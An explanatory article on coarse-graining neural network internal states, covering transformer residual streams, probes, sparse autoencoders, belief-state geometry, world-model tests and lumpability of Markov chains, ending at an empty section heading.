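# Coarse-graining a neural network's internal states, and when a coarse description still identifies one state

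## Activation patterns, features and coarse descriptions

An artificial neural network turns an input into an output through many intermediate values, called activations, which together make up its internal state. A full description of that state lists every value, while a coarse description keeps only a summary, such as the cluster in which the values fall, a set of meaningful properties that some method reads from them, or a single word like "refusing" or "desperate". Researchers in interpretability, the study of what goes on inside trained networks, work mostly with coarse descriptions because a list of several thousand numbers means little to a human reader. Physicists have long described gases and magnets in the same way and call the practice coarse-graining. Applying it to neural networks raises the questions of when two different lists of values count as one state and whether a partial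 set of measurements can identify the network's state.

### What counts as the internal state

The simplest case is a feed-forward network, where numbers pass in one direction from the input through one or more layers of neurons to the output. Each neuron multiplies its inputs by weights, adds up the results and passes the sum through a curved function. In *Coarse-Graining Hidden Representations*, Mele, Castagna and colleagues (2026) studied small networks with a single hidden layer (a layer between input and output), including one with 30 hidden neurons trained to tell handwritten 1s from 7s. For each image, the hidden layer produces 30 values between −1 and 1. That list is an activation pattern, which means the full list of activation values at a stated place in the network. Statistical physicists would call it a microstate. The place hardly needs stating here, because the image affects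 the output only through those 30 values and nothing carries over from one image to the next.

Where activations are measured matters a great deal in a transformer, the architecture behind most current language models. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or parts of words) and gives each token position its own vector, an ordered list of numbers. The vector passes through a stack of layers, each of which adds to it twice, and the running total is called the residual stream. The first addition, from the attention step, brings in information from earlier positions. The layer computes a query, a key and a value from each position's vector, compares the current position's query with the keys at all positions so far, and adds a weighted mixture of the values, with most weight on the positions whose keys match best. The second addition comes from a small feed-forward network that works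 on each position separately. After the last layer, the model converts the final position's vector into a probability for every possible next token. To avoid recomputing the keys and values of past tokens, software stores them in the KV cache, and the attention step for each new token reads them from there.

"Internal state" could mean any of several lists of numbers, and a claim that a model is in some state has no definite meaning until we know which list it concerns. *The Residual Stream Is All You Need* (Qasim, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives figures for Gemma 3-4B, a language model with 34 layers. The residual vector at one layer and one position holds 2,560 numbers, or 5 kilobytes, while the keys and values for that token take up 136 kilobytes across all layers. For a prompt of 100 tokens, the residual vectors at all positions contain 256,000 numbers in one layer and about 8.7 million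 across all 34 layers.

One of the lists is complete in the sense that it determines the probabilities for the next token. Qasim and colleagues prove this for the vectors at all positions of any one layer in a transformer of the standard design. Queries, keys and values are computed from those vectors by fixed operations, and so is everything in the layers above, so the earlier history can't affect the output in any other way. As a check, they took the vectors that a small model produced for a question about the capital of Australia and substituted them for the vectors from a question about the language of France. Substitution at each of the model's 30 layers produced the answer "Canberra", with exactly the probabilities of the Australian question. The check could hardly have failed, since a network that holds all of one question's vectors at some layer carries out that question's computation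 from there on. The proof needs one amendment for layers whose attention covers only a sliding window of recent tokens (29 of the 34 in Gemma 3-4B), where the keys also depend on a token's place within the window.

A record of layer 20 at every position can be enough to determine the next token but not the rest of the text. Each new token is processed from the first layer up, and attention in the lower layers uses keys and values computed there at earlier positions. The layer-20 record does not hold these in a directly usable form, and a record of a single position holds even less. Replacing the latest vector and leaving the KV cache unchanged changes only part of what affects the continuation.

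In *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) prove that, with probability one over its random starting weights, a standard transformer gives any two different prompts different last-position vectors, and that ordinary training preserves this property. They also compared the vectors for 100,000 prompts, about 5 billion pairs, and found no two identical in any model they tested. In principle, the last vector therefore identifies the whole prompt and everything that prompt could lead to.

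The two findings are compatible because a vector can distinguish prompts in ways that the network does not go on to use. The vector that leaves the top layer is used only to choose the next token; later positions use keys and values computed from the vectors that enter each layer. A minute numerical difference can also distinguish one prompt from another without affecting any later step. The recovery procedure that Nikolaou and colleagues built uses the vectors at every position, not just the last. It relies on the fact that the vector at position *t* depends only on the first *t* tokens. *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (2026) starts from the same fact. The procedure tries candidate tokens at the first position until the computed vector matches the observed one, then repeats this for each later position. It rebuilt 100 prompts of 20 tokens each without an error from the vectors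 of GPT-2 Small, an early language model. Nikolaou and colleagues leave efficient recovery from the last vector to future work.

Ordinary training does not push a transformer to gather everything it needs into the current vector. *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (Teoh, Tomar and colleagues, 2025) attributes this to the architecture. The memory grows with the text and attention can always look back, so nothing rewards compressing the history into a belief state, a summary that predicts all future tokens as well as the full history does. *The Belief State Transformer* (2024) reported that transformers which only read forwards did not form a compact belief state in its tests. Both papers offer training methods that add the incentive to form one, so the shortfall comes from the usual way of training and not from transformers as such.

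### Coarse-graining as a way of sorting

The temperature of a gas is a standard example of a coarse description. A microstate of the gas lists the position and velocity of every molecule, while temperature depends only on the average energy of their random motion. If two identical molecules swap velocities, the microstate changes but the temperature stays the same. *From cacophony to hierarchy* (Chandaria, Muñoz Morán and colleagues, 2026) describes coarse-graining as grouping microstates that are equivalent with respect to some property of interest, and insists that this is a well-defined mathematical operation, not a figure of speech. The result is a partition, a set of non-overlapping groups that together cover every possible microstate. For a neural network, a coarse-graining is a rule that sorts every activation pattern into exactly one group and records only the group. Each group, treated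 as a single state, is a coarse state or macrostate, and the name or value people give it is its state label.

Several operations that look different are coarse-grainings under this definition. The simplest is to keep some neurons and ignore the rest. Mele and colleagues first replaced each of the 30 hidden values with its sign, which leaves 2³⁰ possible patterns, a little over a billion. They then kept only a subset of the neurons. With ten neurons kept, the sign patterns fall into 1,024 groups of about a million each, and the members of a group can't be told apart from the ten signs alone.

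Some subsets of neurons preserve more than others of the same size. Mele and colleagues chose neurons by a statistical criterion based only on how often each sign pattern occurs, without using the correct labels. On the handwritten digits, networks cut down to about three to twelve neurons this way typically classified much more accurately than most networks cut down to the same number at random. The advantage faded as the subsets grew, as one would expect when most of the layer is kept either way.

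Rounding is a coarse-graining too, since it merges all patterns that round to the same values. In *Transformer Injectivity & Geometric Robustness*, von Strauss (2025) measured how coarsely activations can be rounded before different prompts become indistinguishable. He extracted last-position vectors for prompts from a pool of 100,000 texts, in models of the LLaMA-3 and Qwen families, and rounded every activation to one of 256 evenly spaced levels (8 bits) or one of 16 (4 bits). If the largest activation in a layer were 30, neighbouring levels would be about 0.24 apart at 8 bits and 4 apart at 4 bits. No two prompts merged at 8 bits. At 4 bits a modest number did, mostly in the deepest layers. His method sets the spacing by the single largest activation in the layer, so one extreme value widens the spacing for all the activations, and a more careful scheme might well have merged fewer prompts.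 Nikolaou and colleagues found no merged prompts at 4 bits, but they rounded the weights, which produces a slightly different network with its own activation patterns instead of merging the patterns of one network.

Clustering is a third kind of rule for grouping activation patterns. A typical method places centre points among the observed patterns and assigns each pattern to the nearest centre. The groups therefore depend on the sample and the distance measure, and two nearly equal patterns can end up in different groups.

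Calling a state "desperate" is also a coarse-graining, provided that a rule determines, for every pattern, whether the word applies. Ordinary words can overlap, so a state might count as both "desperate" and "afraid". These two words partition the states only if each of their four combinations (both, only "desperate", only "afraid", neither) is treated as a separate group.

The grain of a description is the amount of detail it keeps. A finer grain separates more activation patterns. Strictly, one partition is finer than another when each of its groups lies wholly inside a group of the other. Temperature and pressure together, for example, are finer than temperature alone. For many pairs of partitions, neither is finer. The signs of neurons 1 to 10 and the signs of neurons 11 to 20 are such a pair, because each separates patterns that the other merges.

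Qualitatively different groups of neurons can be the most informative depending on how many are kept, so the best coarse description is not always the best fine one with some details left out. Aldrigo, Menichetti and Potestio (2024) found this in *Low-resolution descriptions of model neural activity reveal hidden features*, which studied Hopfield networks, an older kind of network that stores memories as stable patterns of neurons with the values +1 and −1. Mele and colleagues found a sharper example in a network of 30 neurons that had learned to tell two kinds of random signal apart. Half of its neurons responded to a restricted stretch of the input and the other half to a wave-like pattern across it. Late in training, the most informative very small subsets came almost entirely from the first half, and those of about ten neurons or more from the second.

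### Features, probes and steering

Single neurons often describe a state poorly because many of them respond to several unrelated things, as Mele and colleagues note in their account of interpretability research. Researchers therefore look for features, which are properties of the input or of the computation that a method reads from the activations, usually as the strength of one direction. One computes this strength by multiplying each activation by the matching entry of the direction and adding the products. For example, the pattern (2, 1) has strength 2 along the direction (0.6, 0.8). A single neuron is the special case of a direction with one entry equal to 1 and the rest 0.

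Representing features as directions allows a network to have more features than neurons, which is called superposition. Suppose two neurons carry three features, whose directions are 120 degrees apart. When only the first feature is active, with strength 1, projecting the activation pattern onto the three directions gives readings of 1, −0.5 and −0.5, and discarding the negative readings recovers the correct strengths. When all three are active with equal strength, the directions cancel and the activation pattern is (0, 0), the same as when none are active. Superposition therefore works as long as few features are active at a time, but when too many are active, different combinations can produce the same activation pattern.

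A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a model trained to undo superposition. It approximates each activation pattern as a sum of directions from a dictionary, which often has many times more entries than there are neurons. Training favours sums with few terms. The reconstruction error is the difference between the original pattern and the sum. A list of the active dictionary entries is also a coarse description, since patterns that differ only in the strengths of those entries, or only in the reconstruction error, share the same list.

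A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to read one label from activations. They collect activation patterns for inputs whose label they already know, such as true and false statements, and fit a direction and a threshold that separate the two sets as well as possible. This partitions the space of activation patterns into two groups with a flat boundary between them. A successful probe shows that the activations contain information about the label, but not whether the network uses the direction. Finding that information is weak evidence on its own, because Nikolaou and colleagues proved that the vector at the last position is almost surely different for every prompt.

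Steering tests whether a direction in activation space influences a network's output. A researcher adds a multiple of the direction to the activations while the network runs and observes how the output changes. If adding a supposed "refusal" direction makes a language model decline harmless requests, the direction has at least some influence on refusing, though the addition may also have moved the activations to values that no ordinary prompt would produce.

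### Three meanings of "identifies one state"

The claim that a description identifies one state may mean any of three things. The most demanding is that the description picks out a single activation pattern. Whether it can do so depends on the set of patterns it has to distinguish. Rounding to 8 bits merges infinitely many conceivable patterns, but it still left a distinct pattern for every prompt that von Strauss sampled.

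A weaker claim is that the description identifies which group of a predefined partition the state belongs to. In Mele and colleagues' classifier of random signals, the output is the sum of the 30 hidden values divided by the square root of 30, and its sign gives the class. The sum therefore identifies the class but not the activation pattern, as temperature does for a gas. If one hidden value rises by 0.1 and another falls by 0.1, the pattern changes while the sum stays the same. To identify the class, a measurement only has to take different values for patterns in different classes. A single number may be enough for this even when 29 of the 30 hidden values are not, because the last value can change the sign if the sum is close to zero.

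The third claim is that the description gives the same label in other contexts, in other training runs of the same network, or by other methods. A description can pass the second test and still fail this one. For example, "Neuron 7 is positive" sorts one network's patterns unambiguously. But renumbering the hidden neurons and moving their weights with them leaves the network's computation unchanged, a symmetry that von Strauss builds into his proofs. Neuron 7 in one training run therefore has no particular relation to neuron 7 in the next. The preferred description may also shift within a single run. In the signal classifier, the neurons with a restricted stretch of input were the most informative half of the hidden layer early in training, and the wave-like neurons were the most informative half by the end, although either half alone was enough to tell the two kinds of signal apart.

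## Sameness by distance, by output and by future behaviour

### Equal and nearby activations

The strictest criterion counts two activation patterns as one state only if every value agrees. This gives a valid partition, but each group contains a single pattern and hardly ever recurs. Nikolaou and colleagues found no two prompts with identical last-position vectors, so each prompt would need its own state label. The criterion also separates patterns that have the same effect, such as two patterns with the same sum in Mele and colleagues' signal classifier. In a transformer, equal vectors at the latest position do not guarantee the same continuation, because it also depends on the KV cache.

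A looser criterion counts patterns as the same when they lie close together, usually by Euclidean distance, the square root of the summed squared differences. The result depends on the scale of each neuron's activation, which is partly arbitrary. Many networks use neurons that output their weighted sum when it is positive and zero otherwise. Doubling such a neuron's incoming weights and bias doubles its activation, and halving its outgoing weights then keeps the network's output the same for every input. Suppose a layer has two of these neurons and three patterns, A = (0, 0), B = (3, 0) and C = (0, 2). A is closer to C than to B. Rescaling the second neuron in this way moves C to (0, 4), so A is now closer to B. With a threshold of 2.5, A and C are one state before the change and two after it. Dividing each activation by its typical spread would undo the rescaling, but the distances would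 then depend on the sample of inputs, and a neuron that barely affects the output would still count as much as one that determines it.

Nearness is also not transitive, so it does not give a partition without a further rule. Suppose three patterns lie on a line at 0, 0.8 and 1.6, and patterns less than 1 apart count as the same. The second matches both the first and the third, but those two do not match each other. One remedy is to merge all patterns connected by a chain of near neighbours, but then a long row of patterns spaced 0.8 apart becomes a single state, however different its two ends are. The other is to draw fixed boundaries, as rounding and clustering do, but a boundary at 1 separates 0.99 from 1.01 while leaving 0.99 in the same group as 0.

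### The same output

Both difficulties disappear if we count two patterns as the same whenever the rest of the network maps them to the same output. Rescaling a neuron, and its outgoing weights to compensate, doesn't change the output, and "has the same output as" is transitive. We only have to specify what counts as the output, since the winning class gives a coarser partition than the exact class probabilities.

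This criterion merges patterns that can still differ systematically, as Yang, Steinhardt and Hu (2023) found with image classifiers in *Are Neurons Actually Collapsed?* They started from neural collapse, which Papyan and colleagues described in 2020. When training continues after a classifier stops making errors on its training images, the last-layer vectors of all images with the same label shrink towards a single point. Yang and colleagues took CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes, and paired the classes under five labels, so that airplanes and dogs, for example, shared one. They then trained ResNet-18, a common image network, on the merged labels only.

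The vectors collapsed into five tight clusters, one for each merged label, but each cluster consisted of two smaller ones that matched the original classes. These smaller clusters were still visible after 1,000 passes through the training data. To measure how much information had survived, the researchers reduced the vectors of each merged class to two dimensions and used a clustering algorithm to split them in two, which gave ten reconstructed labels. A linear classifier trained on the vectors with these labels reached over 93% accuracy on the original ten-class test, about as good as the same network trained on all ten labels from the start. The researchers set the number of clusters at two per merged class and matched clusters to class names in whichever way gave the best score. These choices can't explain the result, because splits unrelated to the original classes would have left accuracy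 near 50%.

Airplanes and dogs are therefore one state by the trained network's label, but two states for a new classifier that reads the same vectors. They are also one state by distance if the threshold is set to separate only the five clusters. The remaining difference between them came from the images, not the labels. The ten original classes formed clusters early in training, and the pull towards five clusters came later. When Yang and colleagues instead split each class at random into two labels, the vectors again grouped by the ten real classes first, and traces of that grouping remained at the end of training.

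The effect appeared in ResNet and DenseNet but not in VGG, an older design, and it was weaker when the merged classes resembled each other. In CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes in 20 natural groups, a network trained on the groups mixed bicycles with motorcycles but kept both apart from buses and trains.

A classifier computes nothing after its output, so a difference between two internal states that does not affect the label has no effect unless someone attaches a new readout. A language model keeps producing tokens, so a difference that does not affect the next token may still affect a later one.

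### The same future

Computational mechanics, which grew out of research on the limits of prediction in chaotic systems, therefore compares whole futures. Shalizi and Crutchfield's *Computational Mechanics* (2001) calls two histories *h* and *h*′ equivalent if they give the same probability to every possible future *f*, of any length: P(*f* | *h*) = P(*f* | *h*′). The resulting groups of histories are called the causal states of the process, where "causal" refers to prediction and not to the effects of interventions. One can build them by grouping histories that agree on the probabilities of the next symbol, then splitting these groups by the probabilities of the next two symbols, then the next three, and so on until no further split occurs.

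No partition coarser than the causal states predicts equally well. *What Is a Macrostate?*, which applies the theory to statistical physics, argues that any other partition that loses no predictive information must subdivide the causal states, apart from exceptions of probability zero. Two histories in the same causal state also still share a causal state after the same symbol is added to both, because they already led to the same predictions for everything after that symbol.

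*Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream* (Shai, Marzen and colleagues, 2024) uses a small process that shows why the second stage matters. The process repeats a cycle of three symbols: a 0, then a 1, then a random bit. An observer who starts at an unknown point in the cycle gives probability 1/3 to each of three phases, "0 due", "1 due" and "random due". If the first symbol is 1, "0 due" is ruled out. "1 due" would always have produced a 1 and "random due" would have done so half the time, so their probabilities become 2/3 and 1/3. The cycle then advances one step, which turns these phases into "random due" and "0 due". If the next symbol is 0, the same calculation gives "0 due" and "1 due" a probability of 1/2 each. The history 01 instead leaves "random due" as the only possible phase.

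| History | Possible phases | Next symbol is 0 | Symbol after that is 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| none yet | all three, 1/3 each | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| 10 | "0 due" or "1 due", 1/2 each | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| 01 | "random due" | 1/2 | 1 |

The three histories count as one state if we compare only the probabilities of the next symbol, but comparing the next two symbols separates all three. Repeating the calculation for longer histories gives seven distinct sets of probabilities in total, so seven labels are enough to predict this process perfectly.

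The Myhill–Nerode theorem, from the 1950s, does the same for systems with fixed rules and no probabilities. It concerns finite automata, which are machines with a finite number of states where each symbol leads from a state to exactly one next state. Two histories are equivalent if exactly the same continuations are legal after both, and the smallest automaton for a set of rules has one state for each group of equivalent histories. Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, illustrate this with a version of Connect Four in which two players drop discs into seven columns until the board is full. If column 3 has one free place on one board and two on another, dropping a disc there is legal on both boards, but doing it twice is legal only on the second.

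In the same game, a program can do well on a test of its next move without recording anything about the board. Vafa and colleagues calculate that if the columns were 1,000 places high, a program that picked one of the seven columns at random would make a legal move in more than 99% of board states.

### Belief states inside transformers

In the three-symbol example, an observer needs only the probability of each phase, so this set of probabilities is a belief state. Shai and colleagues asked whether transformers trained only to predict the next token form belief states. They generated training data from hidden Markov models, processes that move at random between hidden states and emit a token at each move. After token *x*, the belief *b* becomes *b*′ = *bT*ₓ / (*bT*ₓ**1**). The entry of the matrix *T*ₓ in row *i* and column *j* is the probability that the process, when in hidden state *i*,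 emits *x* and moves to state *j*. The symbol **1** is a column of ones, so the division makes the new probabilities add up to one.

Their first process, Mess3, has three hidden states and three tokens. A belief is then three probabilities that sum to one, which we can draw as a point in a triangle. The researchers trained a four-layer transformer with 64 activations per position, computed the ideal belief for every input and fitted a linear map from the last layer's activations to those beliefs. The mapped activations reproduced the fractal pattern of the ideal beliefs. This pattern emerged gradually during training, and when the researchers fitted the map on only 20% of the inputs, it also appeared in the rest. When they shuffled the beliefs among the inputs and fitted the map to those instead, the mapped points collapsed to the centre of the triangle, so the original pattern was not an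 artefact of the fitting.

No finite list of labels is exact for Mess3, because its belief states form a fractal. Each of the three tokens maps the whole triangle of possible beliefs into a smaller region inside it, which gives three regions after one token, nine after two and 27 after three. Since no token reveals the hidden state with certainty, this process never settles on a few fixed points, and the three hidden states that generate the data give rise to infinitely many belief states. Any finite list must therefore put two different beliefs under one label, and in Mess3 different beliefs also give different probabilities for the next token. The transformer was given only texts of up to ten tokens, of which there are 88,572, but each extra token of length triples the number of longest texts. Distance in the triangle is meaningful because the coordinates are probabilities, and beliefs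 that lie close together give nearly the same probability to every future. A moderate number of labels could therefore still predict nearly as well as the exact beliefs.

The next-token probabilities already distinguish the beliefs in Mess3, so this experiment can't show whether a transformer retains more than it needs for the next token. This can be tested with a second process, which emits two random bits and then a third bit that is 1 if exactly one of the first two was 1. Many of its 36 belief states share their next-token probabilities. Shai and colleagues found no good representation of the beliefs in any single layer, including the last, but they found one when they joined the activations of all layers. Distances between the beliefs read from the network agreed closely with distances between the ideal beliefs (R² = 0.95, where 1 is a perfect fit) and poorly with distances between next-token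 predictions (R² = 0.31). The transformer had kept distinctions that make no difference to the next token, but the last layer had largely lost them, since it only has to supply that token.

The linear maps have the usual limit of probes, and Shai and colleagues note that they did not test whether the network performs the belief update itself. *Constrained belief updates explain geometric structures in transformer representations* (2025) addresses this question for Mess3-type processes. The ideal update processes tokens one at a time, whereas attention combines all earlier positions at once. The paper derives a constrained version of the update that attention can perform, and uses it to predict the attention weights, value vectors and residual stream geometry in trained networks.

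Size is another problem, because the beliefs for a realistic board game would need more dimensions than the residual stream has. The original processes had at most five hidden states. Splitting the description into parts would save space. For example, two independent processes with three hidden states each have nine joint states, so a general joint belief takes eight free numbers, while two separate beliefs take four in total. *Transformers learn factored representations* (2026) studied processes whose parts do not interact. *Beliefs in feedback* (2026) extended the result to two processes that respond to each other's symbols, and recovered the beliefs about each process from the last layer with an R² of at least 0.992. These processes are small and artificial, so the evidence for exact belief states does not cover natural language.

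### Whether models merge and separate states correctly

Vafa and colleagues tested which continuations a model accepts, without using its activations. Their compression test takes two histories that lead to the same true state, samples continuations that the model accepts after one, and checks whether the model also accepts them after the other. A single mismatch counts as a failure. Their distinction test takes two histories that lead to different states and finds the shortest continuations that are legal after the first but not the second. Recall is the share of these continuations that the model also accepts only after the first, and precision is the share of the distinctions the model makes that match real ones.

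The main experiment used directions for taxi rides in Manhattan, on a map with 4,580 intersections. A state consists of the current intersection and the destination. The researchers trained transformers on three kinds of route: shortest paths, shortest paths with random variation to imitate traffic, and random walks.

| Training routes | Next turn legal | Probe finds intersection | Compression | Distinction precision | Distinction recall |
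|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest paths | 1.00 | 0.91 | 0.10 | 0.35 | 0.20 |
| Shortest paths with variation | 1.00 | 0.92 | 0.05 | 0.37 | 0.24 |
| Random walks | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.50 | 0.99 | 1.00 |

In the last row, a linear probe recovered the current intersection from the activations 99% of the time. Yet for half of these coarse states, the model accepted different continuations depending on the route taken there. The same model scored 100% on compression when the test used single next turns instead of longer continuations.

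Such failures had practical consequences. When the researchers replaced one turn in ten with the legal turn the model ranked lowest, the share of valid routes from the shortest-paths model fell from 99% to 6%. The random-walk model handled detours far better. Training data made a similar difference in the board game Othello, where a model trained on championship games scored 0.00 on compression and one trained on randomly generated games scored 0.98. Language models of the time also did poorly on compression in a small seating puzzle. GPT-4 scored 0.21, although it solved every fully specified puzzle.

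The scores depend on what counts as accepting a continuation. Vafa and colleagues required every token to have a probability of more than 1%. At a threshold of 10%, the random-walk model's compression score fell to 0.16. At one in a million, it rose to 0.99, but distinction recall dropped to 0.11 because the model then accepted nearly everything. Probabilities of 0.9% and 1.1% fall on opposite sides of the 1% threshold, so two almost identical predictions can count as a failure to compress. Comparing futures removes the arbitrary scale of the activations, but applying the comparison to a real model still requires choosing a tolerance.

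In 2025, Teoh and colleagues repeated the Manhattan test with random walks and six passes through the data instead of one. Standard training reached a compression score of 0.65. Their method, which also trains the model to predict its next hidden vector, reached 0.71. It also raised the share of valid routes under frequent random detours from 85% to 95%. Longer training and the added objective seem to help, but neither brought the compression score close to 1.

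Models that merge states incorrectly may be following a coarser partition. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) tested this in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* by giving each true state a random label, 0 or 1, and training a model briefly on 100 labelled examples. A model that generalises by state should give new histories the same label when they lead to the same state, and over many random labellings it should treat different states differently. They scored an Othello transformer on the second property, from 0 for no separation to 1 for perfect separation. Pairs of boards with different legal next moves scored 0.625, while pairs of different boards with the same legal next moves scored 0.458. The gap appeared in all five network designs they tried. When they trained models to reconstruct the board, the reconstruction was often wrong but still had the right set of legal moves.

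This seems to conflict with the finding of Shai and colleagues that transformers keep distinctions that are not needed to predict the next token. Both can be true, because a linear map finds any distinction present in the activations, however small, while brief retraining favours the distinctions that are easiest for the network to use. The score of 0.458 is also well above zero, so boards with the same legal moves had not merged completely. Judging an Othello model by what its activations contain therefore separates more states than judging it by how it generalises.

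### What a coarser description loses

Merging causal states makes a description simpler at the cost of predictive information, and the cost can be calculated. Let *F* be the future, *P* the full past and *R* the group to which a partition assigns the past. The entropy H[*F*] measures uncertainty about the future in bits, and H[*F* | *R*] measures what remains, on average, once the group is known. As *An Algorithm for Pattern Discovery in Time Series* sets out, the group carries this much information about the future:

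I[*F*; *R*] = H[*F*] − H[*F* | *R*]

Since H[*F*] is the same for every partition, the best partition of a given size is the one that leaves the least uncertainty. The loss compared with the full past is

I[*F*; *P*] − I[*F*; *R*] = H[*F* | *R*] − H[*F* | *P*],

which is zero for the causal states.

The cycle of 0, 1 and a random bit illustrates the trade-off. After a long history the observer knows the phase, and each of the three phases occurs a third of the time. The next symbol is uncertain only when the random bit is due, and that one bit of uncertainty averages to 0.33 bits over the cycle. If we merge "1 due" with "random due", the next symbol in the merged group is 1 three times out of four, which leaves 0.81 bits of uncertainty. The group occurs two thirds of the time, so the average is 0.54 bits, which is 0.21 bits more than before the merger. The table gives this increase for each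 possible merger of two phases.

| Merged phases | Bits lost, next symbol | Bits lost, next two symbols | Bits lost, unlimited future |
|---|---|---|---|
| "1 due" and "random due" | 0.21 | 0.33 | 0.67 |
| "0 due" and "random due" | 0.21 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| "0 due" and "1 due" | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.67 |

Each of the three mergers reduces the description from three labels to two. The first two are equally good at predicting the next symbol, but the first is clearly better at predicting the next two. Over an unlimited future all three are equally good, because later symbols eventually reveal the phase. So the best two-label description depends on how far ahead it has to predict. The calculation does not show whether the merged groups predict one another, a property called lumpability.

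## Coarse states that follow rules of their own

A partition that discards information about the future may still predict its own next coarse state as well as the full microstates do. Causal states must meet a broader requirement, since they have to predict everything the system will emit. If the current coarse state gives the right probabilities for the next one, the partition follows a rule of its own, and one can compute the sequence of coarse states without looking at the finer detail.

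### The lumpability condition

The precise condition applies to Markov chains, which are processes where the probabilities for the next state depend only on the present state. It comes from the mathematicians Kemeny and Snell. A chain is lumpable with respect to a partition if, for any two groups A and B,

the sum of P(*x* → *y*) over all *y* in B is the same for every *x* in A.

A and B may be the same group, so all members of a group must also have the same probability of staying in it. *Perspectives on Multi-Level Dynamics* (Atay, Banisch and colleagues, 2018) illustrates the condition with Kemeny and Snell's example of the weather in the Land of Oz.

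| Today | Sun tomorrow | Rain tomorrow | Snow tomorrow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sun | 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Rain | 1/4 | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| Snow | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/2 |

Suppose we merge rain and snow into "bad weather". A rainy day leads to bad weather with probability 1/2 + 1/4 = 3/4, and a snowy day with probability 1/4 + 1/2 = 3/4. Because these probabilities are equal, the merger succeeds and leaves a two-state chain, in which bad weather always follows sun and follows bad weather with probability 3/4. The type of bad weather tomorrow still depends on whether today is rainy or snowy, since rain is twice as likely after rain as after snow.

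Merging rain and sun into "no snow" fails because the label alone doesn't determine the forecast. The next day is also snow-free with probability 3/4 after rain, but 1/2 after sun. Merging sun and snow fails too, because the probability of rain the next day is 1/2 after sun but 1/4 after snow.

The failed merger gives the coarse process a memory. The first snow-free day after a snowy one is equally likely to be sunny or rainy, so the probability of snow on the next day is the average of 1/2 and 1/4, or 0.375. After two snow-free days in a row, the second was rainy with probability 4/5, mainly because sun never follows sun, and the probability of snow drops to 0.30. After three it is about 0.32. Although the present label is "no snow" each time, the forecast depends on how long the snow-free spell has lasted, whereas in the full weather chain it depends only on the present day's weather.

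Rain and snow can be merged because swapping their names throughout the table leaves the table unchanged. Atay and colleagues prove that groups built from such symmetries are always lumpable. A larger example is the Ehrenfest urn, an old model of diffusion with *N* numbered balls in two urns. At each step one ball, chosen at random, moves to the other urn. If *k* balls are in the first urn, that number falls by one with probability *k*/*N* and otherwise rises by one, whichever balls they are. In the long run every arrangement is equally likely, so a full description of 100 balls takes 100 bits. The count carries only about 4.4 bits, by a formula in Chakraborty's *Nonequilibrium Statistical Mechanics* (2026). A coarse description can therefore omit more than 95% of the information and still give the exact probabilities of its own next value.

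Small departures from symmetry are enough to break lumpability. Atay and colleagues studied 100 simulated voters in two communities of 50, each voter holding opinion 0 or 1 and mostly copying others from the same community. The total number of voters with opinion 1 is not lumpable. If all 50 voters with opinion 1 live in one community, voters rarely meet a different opinion, because everyone in their own community agrees with them. If the same 50 are spread over both communities, disagreements are common and opinions change faster. Counting each community separately restores the symmetry and lumpability, but requires 2,601 coarse states instead of 101.

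### Labels without memory can still hide useful detail

Lumpability in Kemeny and Snell's sense is also called strong lumpability, because it guarantees a memoryless coarse process from any starting distribution. Under weak lumpability, the coarse process is memoryless only for certain starting distributions. Rosas, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *Software in the natural world*, adapt an example with four states. States 1 and 3 each lead to 1 or 2 with equal probability, and states 2 and 4 each lead to 3 or 4 with equal probability. The coarse description merges states 1 and 2 into A, and 3 and 4 into B. If all four states are equally likely at the start, the sequence of As and Bs behaves like a series of fair coin flips, so earlier labels don't help predict the next one. But the full state determines the next label, because 1 and 3 always lead to A and 2 and 4 always lead to B.

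Rosas and colleagues exclude such cases with informational closure. Let *M* be the history of microstates, *L* the history of labels and *G* the future labels. The description is informationally closed if

I[*M*; *G* | *L*] = 0,

which means that the microstates add nothing to a prediction from the labels so far. The condition uses the whole history of labels, so a closed description may still have a memory. The three-phase process of a 0, a 1 and a random bit is an example. If we merge "1 due" with "random due", the labels run "merged", "merged", "0 due" and so on in a cycle. The label "merged" alone leaves the next label open, but together with the label before it there is no doubt.

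The two questions are therefore independent, and the examples cover all four combinations of answers.

| Process and merger | Do earlier labels help, given the present one? | Does the full state help, given all labels so far? |
|---|---|---|
| Oz weather, rain with snow | no | no |
| Oz weather, rain with sun | yes | yes |
| Four-state chain, 1 with 2 and 3 with 4 | no | yes |
| Three-phase cycle, "1 due" with "random due" | yes | no |

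Rosas and colleagues relate closure to lumpability through a system's causal states. A strongly lumpable grouping of these states gives an informationally closed description. A weakly lumpable grouping guarantees only what they call computational closure, meaning that the causal states of the coarse process are themselves groups of the system's causal states. The four-state chain has this weaker property only for some starting distributions. If it starts in state 1, the next label is certain to be A, so the labels stop resembling coin flips at the first step.

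One of their cases is a Hopfield network, a neural network whose *n* neurons store patterns *p*¹, *p*², and so on, each a list of values +1 and −1. The weight between neurons *i* and *j* is the sum of *p*ᵢ*p*ⱼ over the stored patterns, divided by *n*. The overlap of the current activation pattern *x* with a stored pattern is the sum of *p*ᵢ*x*ᵢ over all neurons, divided by *n*. It equals 1 for a perfect match and −1 for the exact opposite. Substituting the weights into the formula for a neuron's input shows that the input depends on the activations only through these overlaps, and the input determines the neuron's probability of being +1 at the next step. For example, suppose four neurons store the patterns (1, 1, 1, 1) and (1, 1, −1, −1). The activation patterns (1, −1, 1, 1) and (−1, 1, 1, 1) both have overlaps 0.5 and −0.5, so both give the four neurons the inputs 0, 0, 1 and 1. The network's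 future therefore has the same probabilities from either activation pattern, although the two patterns differ in two of the four neurons.

The list of overlaps is closed because the weights contain nothing except the stored patterns. Training by other methods doesn't guarantee a closed description, and obvious summaries often fail. Atay and colleagues make this point about models of brain tissue that replace a population of neurons with its average voltage. Those models assume that the average output of the neurons equals the output of a neuron at the average voltage. This is generally false when the response is a curve, so what the population does next depends on the spread of the voltages as well as their average. For example, if neurons pass on positive inputs and output zero otherwise, the inputs (1, −1) and (0, 0) have the same average, but their average outputs are 0.5 and 0.

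### Mental states as stable partitions

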